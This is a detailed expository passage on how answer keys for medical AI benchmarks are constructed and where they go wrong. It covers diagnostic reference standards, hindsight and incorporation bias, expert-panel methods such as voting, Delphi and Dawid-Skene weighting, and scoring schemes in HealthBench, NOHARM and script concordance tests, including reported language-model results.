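A case record may give a diagnosis with two parts, such as "tuberculosis of the spine in a patient with HIV infection". A list that includes tuberculosis but not HIV might be marked right or half right, depending on the grader. Patients with several diagnoses are a minority even among the hardest cases. In *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases in the Undiagnosed Diseases*, Gimeno, Tinker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of all 2,799 participants in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network up to January 2024. Of the 766 with a diagnosis, 4.0% had two and 0.5% had three. The share would surely be higher among elderly patients on a general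 ward, who commonly have several diseases at once.

A benchmark's score depends on how detailed a diagnosis must be to count as correct. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the clinical summaries of 90 patients whom the network had since diagnosed. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's list contained the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%). For another nine, it contained the right condition but not the genetic subtype, and including them raises the score to 23.3%. A family planning another child may need to know the subtype, while the broader diagnosis might be enough for a doctor choosing the next test. Either standard is reasonable, but a benchmark needs to state which one it uses, since the choice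 nearly doubles the score here.

Sometimes the vignette doesn't contain enough information to reach the printed diagnosis. UDN physicians had made only 5.6% of those 90 diagnoses by reviewing the records. The rest needed further work, so for many of these patients the best possible answer at the time was probably a short list and a request for the right test. The problem is milder in the conferences, where the final diagnosis may include a species of fungus or a particular mutation that only the withheld test result could reveal. A grader who insists on the full wording would then mark down a test-taker for not knowing that result. Some of the 16% of cases in which o3 failed to list the reference diagnosis may be of this kind.

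### When the answer rests on the question

The opposite problem is a reference answer that is too easy to reach because the people who set it used the same evidence that the test-taker sees. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this incorporation bias. It arises when the test under study is part of the standard it is judged against, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. In one example, researchers tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blockage in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. They used the surgeons' decision to operate as the standard, but surgeons look at the scans before deciding. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* found the same mistake in ten of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns. Those ten compared the blood test with another test that was itself part of the definition of infection.

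In a case record, the bias depends on what confirmed the diagnosis. If the vignette describes a shadow on the lung and a later biopsy shows lymphoma, a test-taker who answered "lymphoma" has predicted a result that wasn't in the vignette. But no single test confirms adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, so doctors diagnose it from a pattern of fever, rash, joint pain and blood results after ruling out other causes. The vignette may include all of this evidence. A model that answers "Still's disease" has then applied the same criteria to the same findings as the patient's doctors, and if they were wrong, its wrong answer will be marked correct.

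A biopsy result isn't always fully independent of the clinical picture, because pathologists normally receive a summary of the patient's illness with the sample, and someone who expects a disease may look harder for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same risk, called diagnostic review bias, when specialists read a confirmatory scan already knowing the result of the earlier scan.

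A diagnostic standard can be independent of the program it tests and still be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of programs that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth, gives an example. An expert who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent standard for a program that reads the X-ray, but those scans pick up only 89% to 91% of the disease that examining the tissue would show. The doctors' diagnosis of Still's disease has the reverse problem, because it may well be correct but agreeing with it adds little evidence that it is.

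### Written by people who know the ending

Hindsight affects a case record even when the proof of the diagnosis is excellent, because whoever prepares the case for publication usually knows the diagnosis. They have to choose from months of notes, and it is natural to keep the odd rash that turned out to matter and cut the headaches that didn't. Even without any dishonesty, the finished vignette can point to the diagnosis more clearly than the patient's symptoms did at the time.

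*Hindsight Bias* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) measured how knowing the correct diagnosis affected the probability estimates of 160 physicians and trainees at four real clinicopathological conferences. Half of them estimated the probability of each of five diagnoses before the correct one was announced. The others heard the correct diagnosis first and then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without knowing it. In the first group, 30% gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, compared with 50% in the second.

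The experiment tested audiences rather than case writers, so it is only indirect evidence about how much a written record reveals. It applies more directly to anyone who checks whether a benchmark question is fair, because a physician who reads the vignette alongside the answer will tend to think a good doctor could have reached that diagnosis. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a course that tries to prevent this by hiding the outcome from instructors as well as students. Benchmark developers could similarly have physicians attempt each vignette before seeing the answer.

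### Dr. CaBot and the undiagnosed patients

Most of these problems appear together in a test that Buckley and colleagues added to the 2026 version of their paper. Alongside CPC-Bench, they had built Dr. CaBot, a program that plays the role of the conference discussant. It searches the medical literature and writes a differential diagnosis in the style of two similar published cases. To test it on patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them, the team ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gave it letters summarizing the cases of people being considered for the UDN.

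*Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* describes the network's two-step process. Clinicians and genetic counselors first review each applicant's records. Patients they think the network can help then come in for a thorough examination, and most have their whole genome sequenced. Of the 72 letters that Buckley and colleagues analysed, 26 concerned patients with a diagnosis from the network's clinical or research evaluation. The other 46 concerned patients with only a suggested diagnosis from the record review. A genetic counselor compared each of Dr. CaBot's answers with the diagnosis or the leading suggestion, and discussed difficult cases with a colleague.

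| Dr. CaBot's answer | Diagnosis from UDN evaluation | Diagnosis suggested from records |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease category | 16 of 26 (62%) | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Specific diagnosis or gene | 13 of 26 (50%) | 33 of 46 (72%) |

There are too few patients to conclude that Dr. CaBot does worse when there is a real answer to check against. It matched the category for 50 of the 72 patients overall. If the type of reference made no difference, about 18 of those matches would fall among the 26 evaluated patients, and 16 did. Dividing the 50 matches between the groups at random would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the evaluated patients to 35 points against them. A study would need roughly 220 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true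 gap of 12 points.

The gap for the specific diagnosis is wider, at 22 points, and chance would produce one that size about 8% of the time. That is suggestive and worth following up, but the 46 may have been easier to diagnose, since a reviewer can suggest a diagnosis from the records only when something in them points to one. The network also selects whom it evaluates. In *Characteristics of undiagnosed diseases network applicants*, the people it turned down were older and had fewer objective findings than those it accepted.

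The 74% also measures something different from the 62%. For the 46 patients without a full evaluation, it is the rate at which Dr. CaBot agreed with experts who had read much the same material. Promising suggestions often turn out to be wrong. Cooperstein and colleagues used an algorithm to propose genes for unsolved UDN patients. Their tests on solved cases implied that about four in five of its high-confidence matches would be right, but clinical review found that the candidates were diagnostic in nearly half of the cases analysed. The experts' suggestions may well be better than an algorithm's. But if the experts were wrong about half of the 46 patients, Dr. CaBot, which matched them on 34, could have been right about anywhere from 11 to 35, because it could have shared their mistakes or been right where they were wrong.

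This would matter even more when comparing two models. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed that an imperfect standard distorts a comparison most when one test tends to make the same errors as the standard and the other doesn't. A model that reasons like the UDN's reviewers would score higher than an equally accurate model that reasons differently.

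The content of the letters seems to have mattered more than the type of reference. The diagnosis did not appear anywhere in 26 of them (a different 26 from the fully evaluated patients). Dr. CaBot got the right category for ten of these patients, named the specific diagnosis for eight and put it first for six. By subtraction, it got the right category for 40 of the other 46, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Many of those 40 letters presumably already mentioned the answer as a possibility, and picking the best candidate from a letter is a useful skill. But eight in 26 is the more relevant figure for a patient whose doctors have no candidate.

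## How a panel of experts agrees on an answer

When nothing in a case record can prove an answer correct, benchmark builders ask several doctors and combine their opinions into one answer. That answer depends heavily on which doctors they ask and how they handle disagreements.

### Questions that no test can settle

Panels are needed most for questions about what to do next. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. Such a nodule has a high chance of being cancer, but the best plan still depends on the patient. Someone who is unlikely to come back may need a biopsy before going home. Someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure could have another kind of scan first, and for a patient with a short life expectancy,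 repeating the scan from time to time may be enough. Even if a pathologist later determines whether the nodule was malignant, that result does not settle whether it was right to wait.

Urgency is also a matter of judgement. To score the triage stage of the NEJM Healer cases, Brodeur and colleagues used lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that three internists had verified for an earlier study. Probability estimates only sometimes need a panel. In five primary care cases, Brodeur and colleagues could compare a model's estimates with reference probabilities from research. If a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses, such research may not exist, and experts' estimates are then the only standard.

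Some diagnoses need a panel too, because no single test confirms them. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies in which at least two experts had worked out the diagnosis from several test results. Thirty were about psychiatric disorders, half of them about dementia, and 17 were about diseases of the heart and circulation.

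### Voting

In the simplest procedure, the experts answer separately and the majority answer counts as correct. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* used this procedure to assess a new test. Three physicians reviewed each patient's data and chose "bacterial", "viral", "no infection" or "indeterminate" without knowing the others' choices. Any label with at least two votes became the diagnosis. If the panel found both bacterial and viral infection, the patient counted as bacterial, because doctors manage mixed and purely bacterial infections similarly.

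Three experts choosing among four labels can each choose a different one. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* classed patients as indeterminate when this happened. Only two paediatricians judged some of the patients, and the discharge diagnosis in the medical record counted as the third vote. This saves effort, but whoever wrote the discharge diagnosis had worked from many of the same findings, so the third vote was not an independent opinion.

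Voting helps because experts make different mistakes. Suppose three experts each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Then:

all three right = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%

exactly two right = 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%

majority right = 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%

With five such experts, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Researchers can save work by asking two experts and calling in a third only when they disagree. In this example, the first two agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time. The third expert decides the remaining 32% and gets 80% of those right, so the answer key is 89.6% accurate, the same as with three votes on every question. This holds only if the third expert judges the case independently. A third expert who sees the first two opinions and tends to side with the more senior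 colleague adds much less.

The 89.6% figure assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. If all three always made mistakes on the same questions, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as one expert. If mistakes always came in pairs, with two experts wrong and one right, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, but that pattern would be unusual. Real panels probably fall somewhere between 80% and 89.6%, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and a misleading vignette may mislead them all. Adding a fourth expert from the same department would probably help less than replacing one of the three with somebody trained elsewhere.

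The experts' level of agreement doesn't show how independent they are. Independent experts of this quality would be unanimous on 52% of questions and right on 98.5% of those. Experts who shared all their mistakes would be unanimous on every question and right on 80%. A benchmark that keeps only unanimous questions could therefore have an excellent answer key or just a panel that shares the same mistakes. It also leaves out the questions on which good doctors disagree. Those are probably harder, so test-takers will score higher without them.

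### Discussion

An expert who is right but outnumbered always loses a vote, but in a discussion can change the other two experts' minds, for example by pointing out a drug interaction they overlooked. At least one of the three independent experts is right 99.2% of the time, so a panel that always adopted the right answer when a member proposed it would be right that often. If the panel always deferred to its most senior member instead, it would be right 80% of the time. Discussion can therefore be much more accurate than voting or clearly less accurate.

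It is unclear which of these is closer to what happens in practice. Bertens and colleagues note that panel members can influence each other for better or worse, and call for research on whether joint or separate decisions are better. The physicians in the *Host-Proteome Signature* study couldn't see each other's labels, to keep group pressure or an influential personality from swaying them.

Two other methods let experts exchange information with less of that pressure. In a Delphi process, experts fill in a questionnaire privately and need not meet. An organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, so nobody knows which opinion is the professor's. The experts then answer again, for a fixed number of rounds or until their answers are close enough. They may still move towards the group's average simply because they can see it, so growing agreement from round to round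 is weak evidence that the final answer is right. Many teams use a "modified" Delphi process, which may start from a draft list or include a meeting, so readers can learn little from the name alone about how anonymous the process was.

The nominal group technique usually takes a single meeting. Members first write down their ideas in silence, then take turns presenting them one at a time until the list is complete. The group discusses the list to clear up misunderstandings. Everyone then ranks the ideas privately, and the chair adds up the rankings. A forceful member can still argue for a favourite but can't keep other people's ideas off the list.

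Knowing what happened to the patient afterwards can also affect the experts' answer. This usually helps with a diagnosis, since a disease often becomes clearer with time, and 21 of the studies in Bertens and colleagues' review gave the panel follow-up information. But it can distort the answer when the question is about a management decision. A panel that knows the patient later had a stroke will probably consider a blood thinner more necessary than it seemed at the time, a hindsight effect like the one Dawson and colleagues measured. Experts who set the correct answers to management questions should therefore see only what the test-taker will see.

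### Giving some experts more weight

A majority vote counts every expert equally, even when one is much better than the others. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time. Their majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the best expert would do better alone. Now suppose that this expert calls a case urgent and the other two disagree. If urgent and non-urgent cases are equally common, and each expert is equally accurate on both, the odds that the case is urgent are:

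(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 3.5 to 1

That is a probability of about 78%, although the vote went two to one the other way.

The difficulty is identifying the better experts without an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a solution, illustrated with anaesthetists' assessments of patients. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as those from a majority vote. It compares each expert's opinions with these answers to estimate how often the expert makes each kind of error, then uses those error rates to weight the opinions and work out new answers. These steps repeat until the answers stop changing. Each final answer comes with a probability, so a benchmark builder can set aside the doubtful ones.

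The basic version of the method also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. If two colleagues share a bad habit, they will agree with each other, so the method will treat them as reliable and give their answers more weight, and it will give less weight to a third expert who is right. The method therefore helps correct errors that come from carelessness or inexperience, but it can amplify errors that come from shared training.

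### How researchers use panels in practice

Most panels are small. In Bertens and colleagues' review, 63 of the 81 studies gave the number of members. Of these, 29 had two members and 18 had three, and no panel had more than nine. This seems low, since researchers convene a panel only when the diagnosis is not straightforward. Members usually decided together, as they did in 51 studies, while 17 studies combined their separate judgements. When members could not agree, some teams brought in another expert or more information, and one team recorded the disease as absent.

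Nearly all the panels worked from written summaries. Only nine studies also gave them original material such as scans, so most panels relied on someone else's account of the test results. In 32 studies, the panel did not see certain results, usually those of the test being assessed. In another 21, the panel saw all the results, which risks incorporation bias.

Readers of these studies often could not tell how the panel had worked. Only 29 of the 81 papers explained how the researchers handled disagreements, and 67 (83%) left out details another team would need to repeat the procedure. Many papers used the term "consensus diagnosis", which could mean that the members had talked until they agreed or simply that there had been a panel. Reporting did not improve over time, even after guidelines for diagnostic research appeared. Researchers also seldom checked whether a panel was consistent, although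 this is easy to do. They can give the panel some of the same patients again, without its earlier answers, and count how often it reaches the same diagnosis.

A later and larger review by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, covers 318 studies. The median panel had three experts, and 13% of the studies did not report the panel's size. In 97 studies, the test being assessed was software, such as an AI program, so these weaknesses already affect a good deal of the evidence on medical AI.

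*The LEADING guideline* now sets reporting standards for panels that make diagnoses. Its drafters excluded articles in which a panel agreed on a treatment strategy, so it may be less useful for writing answer keys to management questions.

### The landmark cases

The six unpublished landmark vignettes come from a set that ten expert clinicians wrote. For *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner and colleagues had the ten summarize 105 difficult cases of real patients. Four diagnostic programs, Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, each produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every patient, and so did the experts as a group. Researchers could use the experts' list as a second standard, to check whether a program had listed the other conditions a good doctor would consider as well as the correct diagnosis. But the experts had written the summaries, so presumably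 at least one of them already knew each case when the group made its list.

Thirty years later, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, chose six of the 105 cases for a trial with physicians. Four physician co-authors selected them by the nominal group technique. They first agreed to look for a broad range of illnesses and to exclude simple cases and exceedingly rare diseases. Each then read at least 50 cases alone and picked at least ten, and the four met again to agree on an order of priority. They stopped at six because no pilot participant had finished more than that in an hour.

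The team also updated how the text presented laboratory results and replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a "purple, red, lacy rash".

The trial needed a new answer key because it aimed to score the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Participants had to name three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and suggest up to three next steps. Three physicians experienced in assessing clinical reasoning tested the scoring on 65 completed cases from 13 pilot participants. The team then revised the rubric (the written list of criteria with points) and chose the final cases, partly based on how well the scorers agreed. This makes the scoring more consistent, but may also have removed some of the cases that doctors would disagree about most.

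During the trial, two scorers marked each case independently, without knowing whether the participant had been allowed to use GPT-4. If their totals differed by more than 10%, they met to discuss the case and tried to agree. The scorers could also accept several versions of a correct answer, so they decided part of the answer key as they marked. This is fair to participants who give good answers that nobody had foreseen, but another team using the same written rubric might give different marks.

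### The Grey Matters cases

The Grey Matters cases started as a podcast series. For their 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues adapted five of them to study how physicians decide when there is no clear right answer. For each case they convened a five-person panel of one study team member, two generalists and two subspecialists in the relevant field. Across the five cases, that makes the 25 experts whom Brodeur and colleagues mention.

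The paper calls the procedure a modified Delphi process. The trial's registration, which Veeva's *Physician reasoning on management cases with large language models* reproduces, differs slightly. It describes panels of four to seven experts who each wrote a rubric alone, then resolved their differences over several rounds of discussion. If the experts did work this way, it is a strength, because a dominant member could not have shaped the others' first drafts. Two pilot groups then tried out the rubrics, and the team refined them again.

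The trial's supplement includes one complete case, worth 23 points. A 72-year-old woman has had an urgent operation to remove a perforated gallbladder. The next day, her heart monitor picks up three 15- to 20-second episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes. Three days later she has another episode that lasts two hours. None of the episodes causes symptoms. The test-taker has to decide whether to recommend a full-dose blood thinner. The rubric gives two points for "yes" and none for "no". It gives up to seven more for naming factors that should influence the decision, such as the patient's preference, her score on a standard scale of stroke risk and the length of the episodes.

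One physician in the trial answered "no" because the operation was recent and the episodes had been short, and suggested a monitoring device and an early appointment with a cardiologist. This answer missed the two points, and the physician scored 8 out of 23. Most of the other lost points were for considerations the physician left out. Still, it is odd that one side of the main decision earns nothing in a case chosen for having no clear right answer. The finished rubric doesn't show whether all five experts thought "yes" was clearly right for this patient or three persuaded the other two.

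The panels tried to make the rubrics as thorough as possible, which helps explain why physicians scored so low. Goh and colleagues warn that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. Any answer the panel considered reasonable could earn points, up to a limit for each question. Wrong answers lost no points, so the rubric contains no agreed list of mistakes. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the rubric rewards a model for listing everything.

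### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) takes points off for bad advice. It uses conversations about health, most of them synthetic, instead of case records. The full benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria for judging a model's next reply, written by 262 physicians. Most of these criteria apply to a single conversation, and no panel had to agree on them.

HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of HealthBench, keeps only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. One, for example, is whether the reply sends a person with an emergency to get help. A criterion counts in a given conversation only if several physicians agreed that it belonged there, and 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations remain. The physicians agreed on what a good reply should do, but they could still disagree about whether a particular reply had done it.

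### NOHARM

For NOHARM, a panel rated bad options as well as good ones. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists with questions about patients. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from a random sample and changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to keep patients from being identified. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases and the recommended answers. In 61% of cases, the team made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details. A case entered the benchmark only if all its specialist reviewers approved both the case and the recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

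The team asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on every case and got 17,278, many of them near-duplicates. A physician, with help from two models, merged these into 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing each other's ratings. The panel of 29 gave 12,747 ratings in total.

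The physicians used a nine-point scale adapted from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a standard way for panels to judge whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, 9 means that not taking it could, and 4 to 6 means that the balance is uncertain. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost.

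Wu and colleagues count three ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. The physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the options, and in 84% they were identical or nearly so. Three people choosing numbers at random would meet the definition only about 19% of the time. However, the 95.5% covers only options classed as appropriate or inappropriate, and an option that badly split the physicians may well have been classed as uncertain. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also count as concordant, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, which the scoring weights at 1, 8 and 24. The physicians clearly agreed on what to do, but the 95.5% is weaker evidence that they agreed on how much each option mattered.

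A fixed rule settled disagreements about severity without discussion. A harm counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it dropped one level. If each physician independently recognized a truly severe harm 80% of the time, all three would recognize it only 51% of the time, compared with 90% for at least two of them. The rule prevented one or two physicians from labeling an option severe on their own, but it probably also missed some severe harms.

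Wu and colleagues' 2026 results cover 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice left out something the patient needed.

A doctor who does nothing can only make errors of omission, so the 37% means that in 37 of the 100 cases, all three physicians thought leaving out at least one particular action could cause severe harm. In the other 63, no test-taker could make a severe error of omission, however little it recommended. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of the rate for giving no advice.

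These percentages are not rates of actual injury. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange without being told.

Models wrote the options, so a good action that none of the eight generated is probably not on the list, and a test-taker who suggests it gets no credit. The physicians who rated the options worked mainly in academic medical centres. Three of them may agree on a test because every patient should have it, or because their own hospitals order it routinely.

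## Scoring against the spread of expert opinion: the script concordance test

A script concordance test keeps the experts' opinions separate, whereas the panels behind the Grey Matters and NOHARM benchmarks combined several opinions into one answer. Medical educators developed the test for students and trainees, decades before anyone tried it on a language model. Its name comes from script theory, which holds that experienced doctors store what they know about an illness as a "script" that links the illness to its usual features and treatments, and that they use this script to judge each new fact about a patient.

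### The question and the scoring rule

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) sets out the standard format. A vignette of a few sentences describes a patient for whom at least two diagnoses or plans are reasonable. The test-taker then reads one hypothesis and one new finding, and marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much the finding weakens or strengthens the hypothesis. For example, a woman with sudden breathlessness might have a clot in the lung, pneumonia or heart failure. The hypothesis is a clot, and the new finding is that she took a long flight last week.

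An answer of 0 means that the finding makes no difference, not that the test-taker doesn't know. Fournier and colleagues point out that it takes experience to say with confidence that a fact is irrelevant. A case usually has about three questions, each with its own finding, and the test-taker has to disregard the previous finding before answering the next. The scale can also apply to tests and treatments. In one example from Fournier and colleagues, an elderly patient may have a clot in the lung. A CT scan could confirm or rule it out, but the contrast dye might damage the patient's kidneys, which have had problems before. The scale for this question runs from "strongly contraindicated" to "strongly indicated".

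To make the answer key, the panel members take the test alone, under the same conditions as everyone else. Nobody tries to bring them to an agreement. The credit for each answer is:

credit = members who chose that answer / members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten doctors answer the question about the flight:

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less likely) | 0 | 0 |
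| −1 (less likely) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 (more likely) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 (much more likely) | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

The test score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage.

Even an excellent doctor can't realistically expect to score 100%. If another doctor's answers follow the same pattern as the panel's, the expected credit on this question is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. Only a test-taker who picks the most popular answer every time gets 100%. Scoring above the experts' own average therefore does not necessarily show better judgement, because it only requires siding with the majority more often than experts do.

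Guessing also earns a higher score than on an ordinary five-option exam. Random answers to the flight question would earn 33% on average, compared with 20% if the panel had been unanimous. If the ten doctors had split evenly across all five answers, every answer would earn full credit, so the question would measure nothing.

The most useful questions lie in between. In *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty*, Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2006) found that questions that divided the panel were better at distinguishing experienced from inexperienced test-takers than questions on which it agreed. The writer of an ordinary exam would probably have rejected the divisive questions as flawed.

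### How many experts the panel needs

A panel that settles on one answer can work with three members, but a script concordance panel needs more because its scoring key has to reflect how opinion divides among doctors in general. Suppose one in five qualified doctors would choose a particular answer. A panel of three has a 51% chance of including none of them, and that reasonable answer would then get no credit. The chance falls to 11% with ten members, 3.5% with 15 and about 1% with 20.

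Consistent with this pattern, Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panel members for an important exam. They say that going beyond 20 brings little improvement and warn that scores become less reliable with fewer than ten. They also prefer doctors with broad experience in the field to narrow specialists, because the test is meant to compare trainees with the profession they hope to join.

AI researchers have found panels of this size hard to assemble. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark for emergency medicine, includes questions of this type but relies on three emergency physicians, because the work requires a lot of specialists' time. Under the standard rule, an answer scored by three doctors can earn only 0, 0.5 or 1 credit. If each doctor chooses a different answer, three of the five answers earn full credit.

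Hudon (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance*, went further by using no human experts. ChatGPT-4o wrote a 32-question test for second-year medical students in Montreal. Three AI systems, each used once with the course notes and once without, formed the six-member "expert" panel that supplied the answer key. The 25 students agreed more closely with the versions that had the notes (a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.41), but this may only reflect the course material they shared. On one question, about what a normal oxygen level implies for severe pneumonia, the students averaged just 0.15 points. Without a human panel, it is hard to tell whether the students or the models were wrong.

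This may be good enough for a practice quiz, where students mainly want explanations, but it would make a poor benchmark for language models because a model would score well by resembling other models.

### Language models on 750 questions

The largest test of this kind for AI comes from Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues, who published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their benchmark, concor.dance, has 750 questions in fields ranging from surgery to psychiatry. The questions come from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, from several countries. Across all the datasets, the team compared models with a total of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

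The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and GPT-4o came first with 63.6%. The published version has ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

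The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They also scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams, though some of that gap comes from the scoring rule, since even experts don't get close to 100%.

Some of the attending physicians may have helped to write the answer key, since doctors like them make up the panels and the ten datasets average 30 attending physicians each (300 in total). This would raise their scores, because a panel member who takes the test has already voted for every answer they give. In the flight example, the ten panel members would average 77% against their own key, but 70% if each doctor's vote were left out when scoring that doctor. That seven-point difference is larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o, so any comparison between models and panel members has to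 leave out each doctor's own vote.

The pattern of the models' answers is more informative than their total scores. McCoy and colleagues found that the models chose the ends of the scale too often and 0 too rarely, and called this "striking overconfidence". Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning were especially prone to it. ICT&Health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models had particular trouble with red herrings, irrelevant facts that an experienced clinician would quickly dismiss, and tended to give reasons why those facts mattered.

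PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible when the situation is uncertain. GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview, R1 and Gemini is consistent with that. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

These results are surprising given those from CPC-Bench, where o3 made much better use of the later findings in a case than GPT-4o did. The results probably differ because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of findings. Most details in a published conference are there because somebody thought them worth printing, so a test-taker loses little by treating them all as clues. A script concordance test deliberately includes findings that should change nothing, so someone who reads meaning into every finding can do badly on it despite doing well on CPC-Bench. An ordinary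 patient's notes also contain many facts that don't matter.

All these models are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reran the 750 questions as part of a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, testing 61 models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the part of the suite that a program can score without a judge. This is weak evidence about its script concordance score, because the ranking combines 19 benchmarks and weights each by the logarithm of its size, so these questions carry only about a twentieth of the total weight. The ranking also compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether the newer ones have caught up with attending physicians.

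### The dispute over validity

Teachers were arguing about the test long before AI researchers began using it. In the harshest critique, *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reviewed the published studies, reanalysed the scores from one test and concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

One criticism of the test is that its answer key can contradict itself. Suppose six doctors think a finding makes a disease more likely, three think it makes it less likely, and one thinks it changes nothing. A test-taker who answers "less likely" earns half a point, although most of the panel believes the opposite. The cautious answer, "no change", earns only 0.17, even though it lies between the other two. Either the finding raises the probability of the disease or it doesn't, so at least one group of experts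 is mistaken, and test-takers who make the same mistake still earn credit.

Lineberry and colleagues also found that the scale favours examinees who stay near the middle. Test writers look for questions that divide the panel, which tends to exclude findings that warrant +2 or −2, because experts often agree on those. Middle answers also attract votes from panellists who lean slightly higher or lower, whereas an answer at the end of the scale has a neighbour on only one side. In the test they reanalysed, examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never using the ends of the scale, and answering 0 to every question would have beaten most of the actual examinees' scores.

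Their remaining objection is about reliability. Most studies reported Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Alpha doesn't show whether a different panel would have produced the same scores, or whether the same person would get a similar score a month later. A habit such as avoiding the ends of the scale could even raise alpha, because it helps the same people on many questions.

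The best evidence in the test's favour is that scores rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 51.6% for medical students, 71.2% for residents and 76.7% for specialists. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* found a smaller difference in general medicine, with averages of 70.4% for 13 general practitioners and 64.9% for 105 students. If the test measured only how people use a scale, specialists probably wouldn't score 25 points higher than students. But some of the rise might reflect training in the same habits as the panel, and this comparison can't separate that from better judgement.

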